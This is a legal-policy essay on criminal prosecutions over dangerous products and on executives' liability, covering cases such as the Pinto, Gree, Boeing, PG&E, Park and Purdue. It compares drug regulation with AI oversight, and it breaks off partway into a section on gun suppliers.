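Prosecutions over dangerous products are too rare to give a useful conviction rate, so most of what we know about them comes from a few well-documented cases. American lawyers often conclude from these cases that prosecutors usually do better when they accuse a company of hiding a danger than when they accuse it of creating the danger. The record mostly supports this, and the exceptions help to explain the pattern.

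### The Ford Pinto

On 10 August 1978, a van hit the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on a highway in northern Indiana. The Pinto, a small, cheap car with its fuel tank just behind the rear bumper, burst into flames, killing its driver, Judy Ulrich, along with her sister and their cousin. The local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, persuaded a grand jury to indict Ford for reckless homicide, which was almost unheard of for a manufacturer. He did not charge the van's driver. The indictment, quoted in Epstein's *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, accused Ford of recklessly approving, designing and building a car that was likely to burn when hit from behind.

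The charge relied on a 1977 state law, according to the Fulton County Post, but Ford had designed and sold the car years earlier. Because a court cannot punish conduct that took place before the law took effect, the prosecution also had to argue that Ford recklessly failed to warn owners or repair their cars in the weeks before the crash. Ford had announced a recall that June, but the family's recall notice did not arrive until early 1979.

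Much of the trial was still about the design. According to Newsweek's reports, reprinted in *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*, former senior Ford engineer Harley Copp testified that people in the car could survive a rear impact at 40 to 50 miles per hour, but that to save money Ford had designed the tank to withstand only 20. In Ford's defense, a former head of the federal car safety agency called the Pinto a "very conventional" car that was no more likely to catch fire than other small cars of its year.

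The jury never saw some of Cosentino's main evidence. The judge excluded Ford's crash tests on earlier Pintos because the 1973 model had a different design. Even Epstein, a law professor who thought the prosecution should never have happened, calls that ruling questionable. Partway through the trial, the judge said in open court that he had probably admitted a lot of evidence wrongly and that a higher court might overturn a conviction because of it. He then refused to admit several documents that Cosentino considered crucial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*.

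Cosentino also needed to show that the collision was fairly gentle, because any small car's tank might rupture in a violent one. He put the difference in speed between the two vehicles at about 15 miles per hour. But Ford's first witness, a hospital orderly, testified that Ulrich had told him before she died that she had stopped on the road to pick up a lost fuel cap. The hospital's head nurse also said that Ulrich had described the car as stationary, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Pinto took blow, witness says in defense of Ford* reported. If the car was stationary, the van hit it much harder than the prosecution claimed.

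The jury's first vote was eight to four for acquittal, and after about 26 hours of deliberation it acquitted Ford unanimously. Some jurors said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe but found the evidence too weak to convict. Cosentino had a trial budget of $20,000, while Ford reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence. Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000. A California jury in a civil case over another Pinto fire had already awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

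Epstein's objection to the prosecution goes beyond the weak evidence. Civil law tells a carmaker to weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent, so he thought it absurd for the criminal law to treat that weighing as proof of guilt. The prosecution said that Ford had refused to fit a $10 part to 20 million vehicles, which would have prevented about 180 deaths and a similar number of injuries. The total cost would have been $200 million, or about $1.1 million for each death prevented if the injuries are ignored. The federal safety agency at the time valued a life at roughly $200,000. (The best-known version of Ford's calculation was actually written for regulators and concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not rear impacts in the Pinto.)

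Epstein would convict Ford only if its own staff had believed that the car was unreasonably dangerous, or had refused even to consider whether it was. He is right that consciously trading safety against cost cannot be enough for guilt. But his test seems too generous to the company, because a manager can be reckless while sincerely thinking that saving $10 justified the risk. If such a manager can be guilty, somebody has to decide which trade-offs are indefensible, and in Indiana that would have been twelve jurors with no fixed standard to apply. The Pinto had met every federal safety standard in force when Ford built it.

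In *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited*, Becker, Jipson and Bruce (2002) interviewed 22 participants and observers two decades after the trial and concluded that the case had influenced the development of corporate liability despite the acquittal. However, people who spent months on a famous trial may overestimate its influence, and American prosecutors have hardly ever tried to bring a similar case against a large carmaker.

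### Gree's dehumidifiers

The accusation in the Gree case was simpler. Gree USA, a Californian company, imported dehumidifiers from its Chinese parent, and some of them overheated and caught fire. Gree USA's chief executive, Charley Loh, and its chief administrative officer, Simon Chu, were also part-owners. According to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*, prosecutors said that the two men received several reports of the defect in September 2012 but kept selling the machines for at least six months before telling the regulator.

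The delay was potentially a crime because of section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. A company that makes, imports or sells a consumer product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it gets information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect in the product could create a substantial hazard. The Commission normally allows 24 hours. Breaking the rule is a crime only if the person acts knowingly and wilfully. Until 2008, prosecutors also had to show that the person had carried on after a formal warning from the Commission. Congress removed that condition that year and raised the maximum sentence from one year to five.

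The manufacturer and its affiliates first paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. A grand jury indicted Loh and Chu in March 2019. In October 2021 the Gree companies agreed to a $91 million criminal settlement. Gree USA pleaded guilty to failing to report, and two companies higher in the group received a deferred prosecution agreement. This was the first criminal case against a company under the Act's reporting rule.

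A Los Angeles jury convicted Loh and Chu on 16 November 2023 of conspiring to defraud the Commission and of failing to report. The jury did not convict them of wire fraud, which prosecutors had also charged. By the time of the verdict, people had reported more than 450 fires involving the wider range of dehumidifiers that Gree had recalled, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

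At the sentencing hearing in June 2025, the government asked for up to ten years in prison and the defence asked for probation. Courthouse News reports that Judge Dale Fischer rejected both, finding that Chu and Loh knew from complaints and tests that the machines could catch fire. Chu received 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh received 40 months and a $12,000 fine. Both appealed against their convictions and sentences, according to the law firm Cooley (2025).

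The verdict may have little bearing on larger companies. Loh and Chu owned part of the business, ran it themselves and received the warnings directly. In a company with many layers of management, the chief executive might truthfully say that no one outside the laboratory saw the test results.

### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in some of General Motors' small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and stopped the airbags from inflating. People at the company had known about the fault for about a decade before the first recall in February 2014. GM eventually compensated families for 124 deaths.

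A carmaker must tell the federal car safety agency about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. In a deferred prosecution agreement in September 2015, GM admitted that staff had known by the spring of 2012 that the ignition switch could disable the airbags, and that it had waited about 20 months to tell the agency. It also forfeited $900 million. Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from the agency, and with wire fraud for assuring customers that its cars were safe while it knew of the problem. They did not charge it with causing any deaths, and they dropped the charges in 2018 after GM complied with the agreement.

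Prosecutors never charged an individual in the GM case. An inquiry commissioned by GM described years of meetings in which engineers, lawyers and safety staff each dealt with part of the problem and nobody took charge of it. Some engineers thought a stalling engine was only an inconvenience because they did not realise it also disabled the airbags. Vicarious corporate liability helped prosecutors settle with the company, but to convict a manager they would have needed to prove that the manager personally understood the danger and deliberately concealed it.

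### Boeing's 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing had extended the system to work in more situations. The Fifth Circuit appeals court attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

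In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They alleged that two employees had deliberately misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, and Boeing accepted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement. Because the charge was for deception, prosecutors did not have to prove that the aircraft's design was reckless or had caused the crashes. The settlement totalled $2.5 billion. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) reports that $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, slightly less than a tenth of the total.

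Mark Forkner, formerly the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only Boeing employee prosecuted. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021. Prosecutors said he had hidden the change to MCAS so that the FAA would require only brief computer-based training for pilots, rather than simulator training that could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per aircraft. They had a 2016 message in which Forkner wrote that he had basically lied to the regulators. But he had added "unknowingly", and the defence said Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change.

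The court dismissed two of the six charges before the trial. In March 2022, the jury acquitted Forkner of the other four in less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. One juror described what had happened as more of a corporate and regulatory failure of communication, according to Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*. Fourteen months earlier, Boeing had admitted that two of its employees intentionally deceived the FAA. Companies have their own reasons to settle, so the admission is weak evidence that a jury would convict the people involved.

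In January 2024, two days before the agreement with Boeing was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, according to the timeline in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by not setting up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because it gave him too little say over the outside monitor.

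Boeing never stood trial. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the case. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors argued that if the case went to trial, a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then face no further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal (*Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, San Mateo Daily Journal), though others fought it.

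O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety, but he granted the dismissal in November 2025, saying he had no authority to refuse it (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge. It held that prosecutors had consulted them sufficiently and that victims' rights law gave it no power to decide whether dropping the case was in the public interest. By late May, the court had also refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). After more than five years, the prosecution had cost Boeing a great deal of money but produced no convictions.

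### PG&E's 84 manslaughter pleas

In June 2020, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest electricity company, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, which in California requires criminal negligence, and one count of unlawfully starting a fire. The fire started in November 2018, when a worn hook, nearly a century old, broke on one of PG&E's transmission towers and dropped a live cable. It destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

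The court fined PG&E about $3.5 million, the most it could impose. The company earned that much revenue in less than two hours. California law capped the basic fine at $10,000 for each count, and surcharges raised that to about $41,000. The judge said a human defendant could have faced 90 years in prison, but prosecutors charged no individual. PG&E had separately agreed to pay fire victims $13.5 billion in cash and shares. Any deterrent effect of the criminal case must have come from the publicity and the conviction, because the fine was trivial compared with that settlement.

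A federal jury had already convicted PG&E in 2016 of knowingly breaking pipeline safety rules before a gas explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, and of obstructing the investigation. The company was still on probation for those crimes when Paradise burned. California prosecutors later charged it with manslaughter over four deaths in a 2020 fire. That case ended in 2023 with the charges dismissed and a $50 million civil settlement, about 14 times the fine for the 84 deaths in Paradise.

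### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

In 1990 a British judge stopped the trial of a ferry operator over a capsizing that killed 193 people, because the prosecution could not show that any one senior person was guilty. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* was meant to solve that problem. It created an offence specifically for companies that kill, with a test based on how senior management ran the organisation. The Act covers duties owed when supplying goods, so prosecutors could use it against a manufacturer.

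In practice they have used it mainly against small employers after accidents at work. There were roughly 25 convictions in the Act's first ten years, and the total is still only in the dozens. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had about eight employees. A young geologist died when the unsupported sides of a trial pit collapsed on him. The company was fined £385,000, more than its annual turnover, and the Court of Appeal accepted that this might put it out of business. PG&E's fine for 84 deaths was several times larger but a negligible share of its income.

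Small companies are still easier to convict, as they were under the old "directing mind" rule. In 2016, a judge stopped the trial of a large organisation, an NHS hospital trust, over a patient's death for lack of evidence. The hardest test for the Act may be the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people in 2017. A public inquiry found in 2024 that manufacturers of the building's cladding and insulation had misled the market about how their products behaved in fires. Police were then still investigating possible corporate manslaughter and had charged nobody.

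### Is concealment easier to prove than a dangerous design?

Several other large American settlements also arose from concealment or deception. Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 for misleading customers about cars that accelerated unintentionally. Takata pleaded guilty in 2017 to fraud over test data for its airbags, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty the same year over software designed to cheat emissions tests. Of the large manufacturers in these cases, only Ford faced a jury over whether its design was criminally dangerous, and the jury acquitted it.

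The law, rather than the strength of the evidence, explains part of this pattern. The United States has no general federal offence of selling a dangerous product, so federal prosecutors, who have most of the money and staff for large corporate cases, charge fraud and concealment instead. State prosecutors can charge homicide, but few could afford a long trial against a carmaker. Counting successful prosecutions therefore cannot show how design cases would fare if prosecutors brought them more often. Prosecutors in other countries occasionally bring such cases. For example, a French court tried Airbus for manslaughter over the loss of Air France flight 447.

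An accusation of lying doesn't guarantee a conviction either. Forkner's jury acquitted him, and the Gree jury convicted on the failure to report but not on wire fraud. PG&E and the small British firms, by contrast, were convicted over the danger itself. PG&E's 2020 pleas are weak evidence of what a jury would have decided, because the company was in bankruptcy and needed to settle its legal problems by a deadline the same month to join a state wildfire fund. But a jury did convict it over San Bruno, where prosecutors could compare its conduct with written rules on keeping records and testing pipes. Similarly, an unsupported pit is plainly not a reasonable compromise between cost and safety. A clear standard for the court to apply seems to matter most. The Pinto jury had none, so it had to decide for itself how safe a cheap car should be.

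A duty to report provides such a standard. Suppose an engineer at Calder Heating, the invented heater maker, emails the director a test report on 3 March showing that thermostats stick and start fires. In June, a tenant dies in a fire. To convict the director of reckless homicide, the prosecutor must prove that a faulty thermostat caused the fire, that the director understood the risk, and that selling the heaters was unjustifiable despite their price and usefulness. To convict the director of failure to report, the prosecutor must prove that the director had the information, that it pointed to a substantial hazard, and that the director knowingly and wilfully did not tell the regulator. The prosecutor can often prove the first two from the report and the date on the email. The offence is complete within days, whether or not anyone later dies, so the prosecutor does not have to prove what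 caused the tenant's death.

Gree's duty began when it had information that reasonably suggested a hazard, whereas GM's began when it determined that there was a defect. GM's version gives a carmaker a reason to delay reaching a conclusion. Either version can also discourage testing, for the reason Arlen gave about internal investigations.

A reporting offence also does little to stop a company selling a dangerous product. If Calder tells the regulator on 4 March and carries on selling the heaters, it has not broken the duty to report, and any prosecution would again depend on whether the risk was justified. An AI developer that found a dangerous capability in its own tests and stayed silent could commit this kind of offence only if a statute required it to tell someone.

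## Why can drug and food executives be convicted without proof that they knew?

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American prosecutors can convict a supermarket president over rats in a warehouse by proving only that he had the authority to deal with the problem and did not. Convicting Gree's managers required more, because prosecutors had to prove that they knowingly hid a defect. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court decisions on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act also contains a more serious offence for people who intend to deceive.

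### A misdemeanour and a felony

The Act makes it a crime to ship "adulterated" or "misbranded" food or drugs across state lines. Food is adulterated if it contains filth or if a company has kept it in unsanitary conditions where it may have become contaminated, so the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone fell ill. A drug is misbranded if, among other things, its labelling is false or misleading.

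Under section 333 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, any violation is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Prosecutors do not have to prove fault. A general sentencing statute has since raised the maximum fine for an individual to $100,000, or more if someone dies. The violation becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead, or has a previous conviction under the section. A second violation can therefore be a felony even if the defendant knew nothing about either one.

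Prosecutors rarely use these powers. TRAC, a database of federal enforcement records, listed six convictions under section 333 for the 2026 fiscal year as of August.

### Dotterweich and Park

The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. An appeal court overturned his conviction because it thought the company was the only "person" that had broken the law, unless the company was just a front for him.

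In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter pointed out that a company can act only through people. If only the company could be punished, its fines might become what a congressional committee had called a "license fee" for an illegitimate business. Frankfurter accepted that the rule could be hard on people who did not know they were doing wrong. But he reasoned that someone had to bear the risk of a bad shipment, and Congress had put that risk on people who could at least find out about the problem rather than on helpless customers. He refused to say which employees were responsible enough to be guilty, leaving that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

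The later case involved a much bigger company, the supermarket chain Acme Markets. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Acme's president, John Park, about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse too, and the agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents and contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty to five counts, and Park stood trial.

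Park argued that he ran a company with 36,000 employees and 874 shops and had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. After the January letter he had consulted Acme's legal vice-president, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive, but he conceded that his responsibilities included sanitation. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250, or $50 a count.

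An appeal court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding that he had done anything wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. It held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. Executives have a duty to look for and correct violations and, above all, to set up measures to prevent them.

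An executive cannot be convicted just for being president, and he can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. Showing only that he delegated the work would rarely be enough for this defence. The court observed that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses free of obvious filth. The 1970 letter also damaged Park's case, because mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities and the letter gave him reason to doubt that his system worked.

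If the law treated the sticking thermostats at Calder Heating, the invented heater maker, as it treats rats in a warehouse, the director who approved another year of sales without hearing about the scorched carpets would have little defence. This is because the director could have ordered an overnight test or stopped the sales.

### Is it fair to punish someone who did not know?

The four dissenters in *Dotterweich* thought that guilt is personal. There was no evidence that Dotterweich knew about the shipments or took part in them. The dissenters thought a court should not attach the stigma of a conviction to someone unaware of any wrongdoing, at least without clearer instructions from Congress than a statute that says only "any person".

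The court in *Park* replied that the duty is demanding, and perhaps onerous, but no more than the public has a right to expect of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. A second, practical argument is that responsibility in a large company is so divided that requiring proof of knowledge would protect any executive who stayed out of the details.

Someone who chooses to run a food company can fairly be held to a high standard of care, but that choice is a weaker reason to convict someone who met the standard and was unlucky. How much this objection weakens the doctrine depends on whether a conviction requires negligence, and the *Park* opinion is ambiguous. The U.S. Supreme Court approved of punishing "neglect where the law requires care" and said that a responsible share in a violation implies some blame, but it did not require the jury to find that Park had been careless.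 In dissent, Justice Stewart agreed with what he called the majority's "language of negligence" but objected that the jury had never heard it. The trial judge had told the jurors to convict if Park was responsible for the situation, without defining responsibility. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if he was guilty.

In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the Act to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the change did not survive negotiations with the House, so executives have had to rely on prosecutors' restraint. In *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, WilmerHale, a law firm that represented the opioid maker Purdue, argues that the government used to charge executives with the misdemeanour only if they were personally responsible or had at least been put on notice, and that it abandoned this policy in the Purdue case. In 2011 the FDA published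 criteria for recommending such charges, including whether the violation was obvious and whether it followed earlier warnings, but these do not bind prosecutors.

### Three months in prison for the DeCosters

The fines in the two Supreme Court cases were small, and neither defendant went to prison. In a later case, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter were sent to prison. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that, by a government estimate, made about 56,000 people ill.

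Tests of the company's hens and barns had been coming back positive for salmonella since 2006, and increasingly often. The DeCosters hired consultants, cleaned the barns and vaccinated hens, but before July 2010 they had tested the eggs only once, in April 2009, and that test was negative. FDA inspectors later found live and dead rodents, and manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also falsified safety records and bribed a federal inspector to release eggs he had held back. The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour. The DeCosters each pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour as responsible officers, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each of them to a $100,000 fine and three months in prison.

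They argued on appeal that jailing someone for an offence without a guilty mind is unconstitutional. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them in *United States v. DeCoster* (2015), arguing that the Supreme Court had allowed fines under the doctrine but had never approved prison for strict liability.

The appeal court in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but each judge read the law differently. Judge Murphy held that the DeCosters had been negligent. She added that the misdemeanour did not require fault, and that the constitution allowed this because the penalty was relatively small and the conviction would not gravely damage their reputations. Judge Gruender agreed that they had been negligent, but he read *Park* as requiring negligence, partly because he thought that jailing executives purely for their subordinates' acts would raise serious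 constitutional doubts. Judge Beam, dissenting, thought that even negligence could not justify prison.

Only one of the three judges accepted prison without fault, so the case is weaker authority for jailing a blameless executive than its result suggests. It is not strong authority on proving negligence either, because the trial judge found the DeCosters negligent at sentencing on the balance of probabilities, a standard they had agreed to in their plea deals. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

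### The peanut executive who knew

The sentence for an executive who knows about the danger can be far longer. Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009. The authorities confirmed 714 illnesses and linked nine deaths to the outbreak. The company had certified products as free of salmonella and shipped them when they had tested positive or had not been tested. In 2014 a jury convicted Parnell of felonies including fraud, conspiracy and selling adulterated food with intent to defraud, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

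Prosecutors used emails and laboratory results to prove that Parnell had deceived his customers. His sentence was so long mainly because wire fraud carries up to 20 years a count, while the Act's own felony carries only three. The size of the outbreak does not explain the difference, since the eggs led to about 1,900 reported illnesses, more than twice as many as the peanuts. The peanut outbreak was deadlier, but prosecutors did not charge Parnell with causing anyone's illness or death.

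### Did convicting Purdue's executives change the company?

The Purdue case is the best-known test of whether the misdemeanour deters. Purdue's opioid painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996. The company later admitted that, until mid-2001, some of its supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, with intent to defraud or mislead. They told sales staff that drug users would find it hard to extract the opioid for injection, although Purdue's own study had recovered about 68% of it from a tablet.

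In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding. Its president, Michael Friedman, its chief lawyer, Howard Udell, and its former chief medical officer, Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible officers. They did not admit knowing about the false claims, and prosecutors did not charge them with knowing. The company and the three men agreed to pay $634.5 million, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, 2007). The executives' share was $34.5 million.

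The prosecutors had agreed not to seek prison. They told the court that convicting the executives on strict liability would send a strong deterrent message to the drug industry. Judge Jones called prison a close question in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al*, but he accepted the deal because there was no proof that the men knew of the wrongdoing. The Sun Journal reported that he sentenced each man to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, and the company to five years of probation.

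The Purdue executives received no prison sentence, and their heaviest punishment may have come from a different part of the government. The Department of Health and Human Services barred all three from federal health programmes for 20 years, later reduced to 12, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Those programmes pay for so much American medicine that few drug companies would employ someone under such a ban, so it could have ended their careers. *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (Fleder, 2012) reports that an appeal court ruled in 2012 that the department could exclude people for this misdemeanour but had chosen the length arbitrarily. The ban undermines the argument that prosecutors need not prove fault because the penalties are small. When Murphy described the DeCosters' penalty as small, she noted that nothing in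 the record pointed to further civil sanctions.

The guilty pleas of 2007 did not deter Purdue. The Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates its next crimes from that year to 2017. Purdue marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect of writing prescriptions with no legitimate medical purpose. It misled the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about its efforts to keep its pills off the black market. It also paid doctors and an electronic health records company to encourage more prescriptions.

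One likely reason is that the first case cost Purdue little compared with what it could earn. Wolfe pointed out in *Penalties for Misbranding OxyContin Are Too Little* that pharmacies sold $9.6 billion of OxyContin between 2000 and 2006, so the $634.5 million came to less than 7% of seven years' retail sales. An affiliate entered the guilty plea, so Purdue Pharma could keep selling OxyContin to patients in federal health programmes. The three executives lost their positions, but the Sackler family, who owned the company, faced no charges and received about $10.7 billion from it between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half of that went on taxes. The 2007 case may still have deterred other drug companies, whose executives might have feared the ban more than Purdue's owners feared the fine.

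Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020 but was not sentenced until 28 April 2026. The sentence was a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture, but the federal government agreed to collect only $225 million, about 4% of the total. It gave up most of the rest so that the money could go to states, local governments and victims through Purdue's bankruptcy. This time prosecutors charged only the company. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo remarked that she had sent dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while the people who started the epidemic would not serve a sentence (Mulvihill, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence*, 2026). She nevertheless called the deal "the best choice that I have" (Bloomberg Law, *Purdue Pharma’s $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge*, 2026).

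The civil lawsuits had much larger effects. A bankruptcy judge approved Purdue's plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. It provides about $7.4 billion for creditors, including up to $7 billion from the Sacklers over 15 years. Purdue's business passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company that the family has no stake in and that does not have to maximise profits, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Purdue's lawyers, Davis Polk. Individual victims expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each.

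### Other opioid prosecutions

Prosecutors did send some opioid executives to prison, but they did it by proving what the executives knew. Insys Therapeutics made a fentanyl spray for cancer pain and bribed doctors to prescribe it, disguising the bribes as speaking fees. Its staff also lied to insurers about patients' diagnoses. In 2019 a jury convicted the founder, John Kapoor, and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy, and Kapoor was sentenced to five and a half years in prison. Insys's former chief executive and former head of sales had pleaded guilty and testified against the others, much as Coffee recommended when he argued for prosecuting companies and managers together.

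Rochester Drug Cooperative, a wholesaler in New York State, kept supplying opioids to pharmacies that its own compliance staff had flagged as suspicious. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2019 and paid $20 million. Prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, with conspiring to distribute drugs illegally, a charge they normally bring against street dealers. (The Supreme Court had upheld a similar conviction of a mail-order drug company in *Direct Sales v. United States* in 1943.) A jury convicted Doud in 2022, and he was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Here too the evidence included warnings from colleagues, which are much easier to prove than an executive's private doubts.

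Advisers can also face charges. In 2013 the consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales, partly by focusing on doctors who prescribed a lot of it. In December 2024 the firm agreed to pay $650 million under a deferred prosecution agreement over a charge of conspiring to misbrand a drug. A former senior partner pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by deleting records of the work and later received six months in prison. As in Purdue's 2020 case, prosecutors charged no individual over the sales campaign itself.

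The Supreme Court has meanwhile required proof of fault where the penalties are severe. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors serving more than 20 years each for prescribing opioids outside normal medical practice. The court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised to prescribe, the prosecutor must prove that the doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorised or intended them to be. It rejected the prosecutors' argument that it was enough if no doctor could reasonably have thought the prescriptions proper. *Ruan* leaves *Park* intact, because the drug-dealing statute contains the words "knowingly or intentionally" and the food and drug misdemeanour does not. But a legislature that wanted long sentences for executives who did not know of a danger should expect resistance from the courts.

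### Which parts of drug regulation do AI developers have?

The misdemeanour works in medicine because extensive regulation sets out in advance what executives must do. Selling a new drug without a licence is an offence. To get a licence, a company has to show in clinical trials that the drug is effective and acceptably safe for a particular use. The FDA then approves a label that states the use, the dose and the known risks. After the drug goes on sale, the company has 15 days to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected.

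These rules give prosecutors records to use as evidence. In the 2007 case, they could compare what Purdue's sales staff told doctors with the company's own study. They also did not have to prove, as patients who sued Purdue did, that the false claims had injured a particular patient. Jones cites a series of courts that threw out patients' cases because they could not prove this.

Licensing has its own weaknesses. OxyContin's original FDA-approved label suggested that the drug's slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, which helped Purdue's sales staff. Arleo criticised the government for approving the drug. The doctrine also doesn't depend on licensing. Acme and Quality Egg did not need approval for each product to sell groceries and eggs, but prosecutors could convict their executives because the law defined adulterated food and inspectors could check for it.

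AI has partial counterparts to drug licensing, trials and labels. The United States and Britain do not require a licence to release a general-purpose AI model. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to obtain approval before release. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish many of the results, which resemble evidence from drug trials. However, they largely choose the tests themselves, and there is no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release. Their published usage policies somewhat resemble drug labels, but no regulator has approved them, and a chatbot has thousands of uses rather than one or two.

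The two regimes are most similar in their reporting rules. The European rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents, the same period as for drug reactions, though the penalties are civil. An AI company might find it harder than a drug company to tell which incidents to report, because a user who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has no reason to complain, whereas a patient with a bad reaction usually sees a doctor.

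The largest gap in applying *Park* to AI is that nobody has defined an adulterated model. Without a definition, a court would have to ask whether an executive had the authority to prevent something the law has not specified. Legislators could more easily prohibit specific failures, such as releasing a model without a required test, than the release of an "unsafe" model. An executive accused of skipping a test could hardly claim to have been powerless to prevent it, since senior people normally approve each major release. But that claim might often be true if the offence were allowing a model to give a single dangerous answer, because developers do not yet know how to prevent every such answer.

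## When does a gun maker or seller answer for a shooting?

The Pinto, Gree's dehumidifiers and Quality Egg's eggs were all defective, but a gun used in a murder has usually worked as designed, so a prosecutor usually has no defect to point to. The prosecutor would have to show that the maker or shop was a party to the buyer's crime or was criminally careless in letting that buyer have the gun. American courts rarely treat a supplier as a party to its customer's crime, for reasons they worked out in cases about sugar, morphine and social media.

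### Suppliers who know about a crime

In the late 1930s, federal prosecutors charged 68 people over 22 illegal stills near Utica, New York. Some had only sold sugar, yeast or cans that ended up with the distillers. One supplier had refused a distiller credit because the distiller's business was "too risky", which suggests the supplier knew what the business was. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court agreed with an appeal court that five suppliers were not guilty of conspiracy. A seller who does not know that the customers have agreed to commit a crime together cannot have joined their agreement. The court did not decide whether someone who knowingly supplies a single criminal conspires with that customer.

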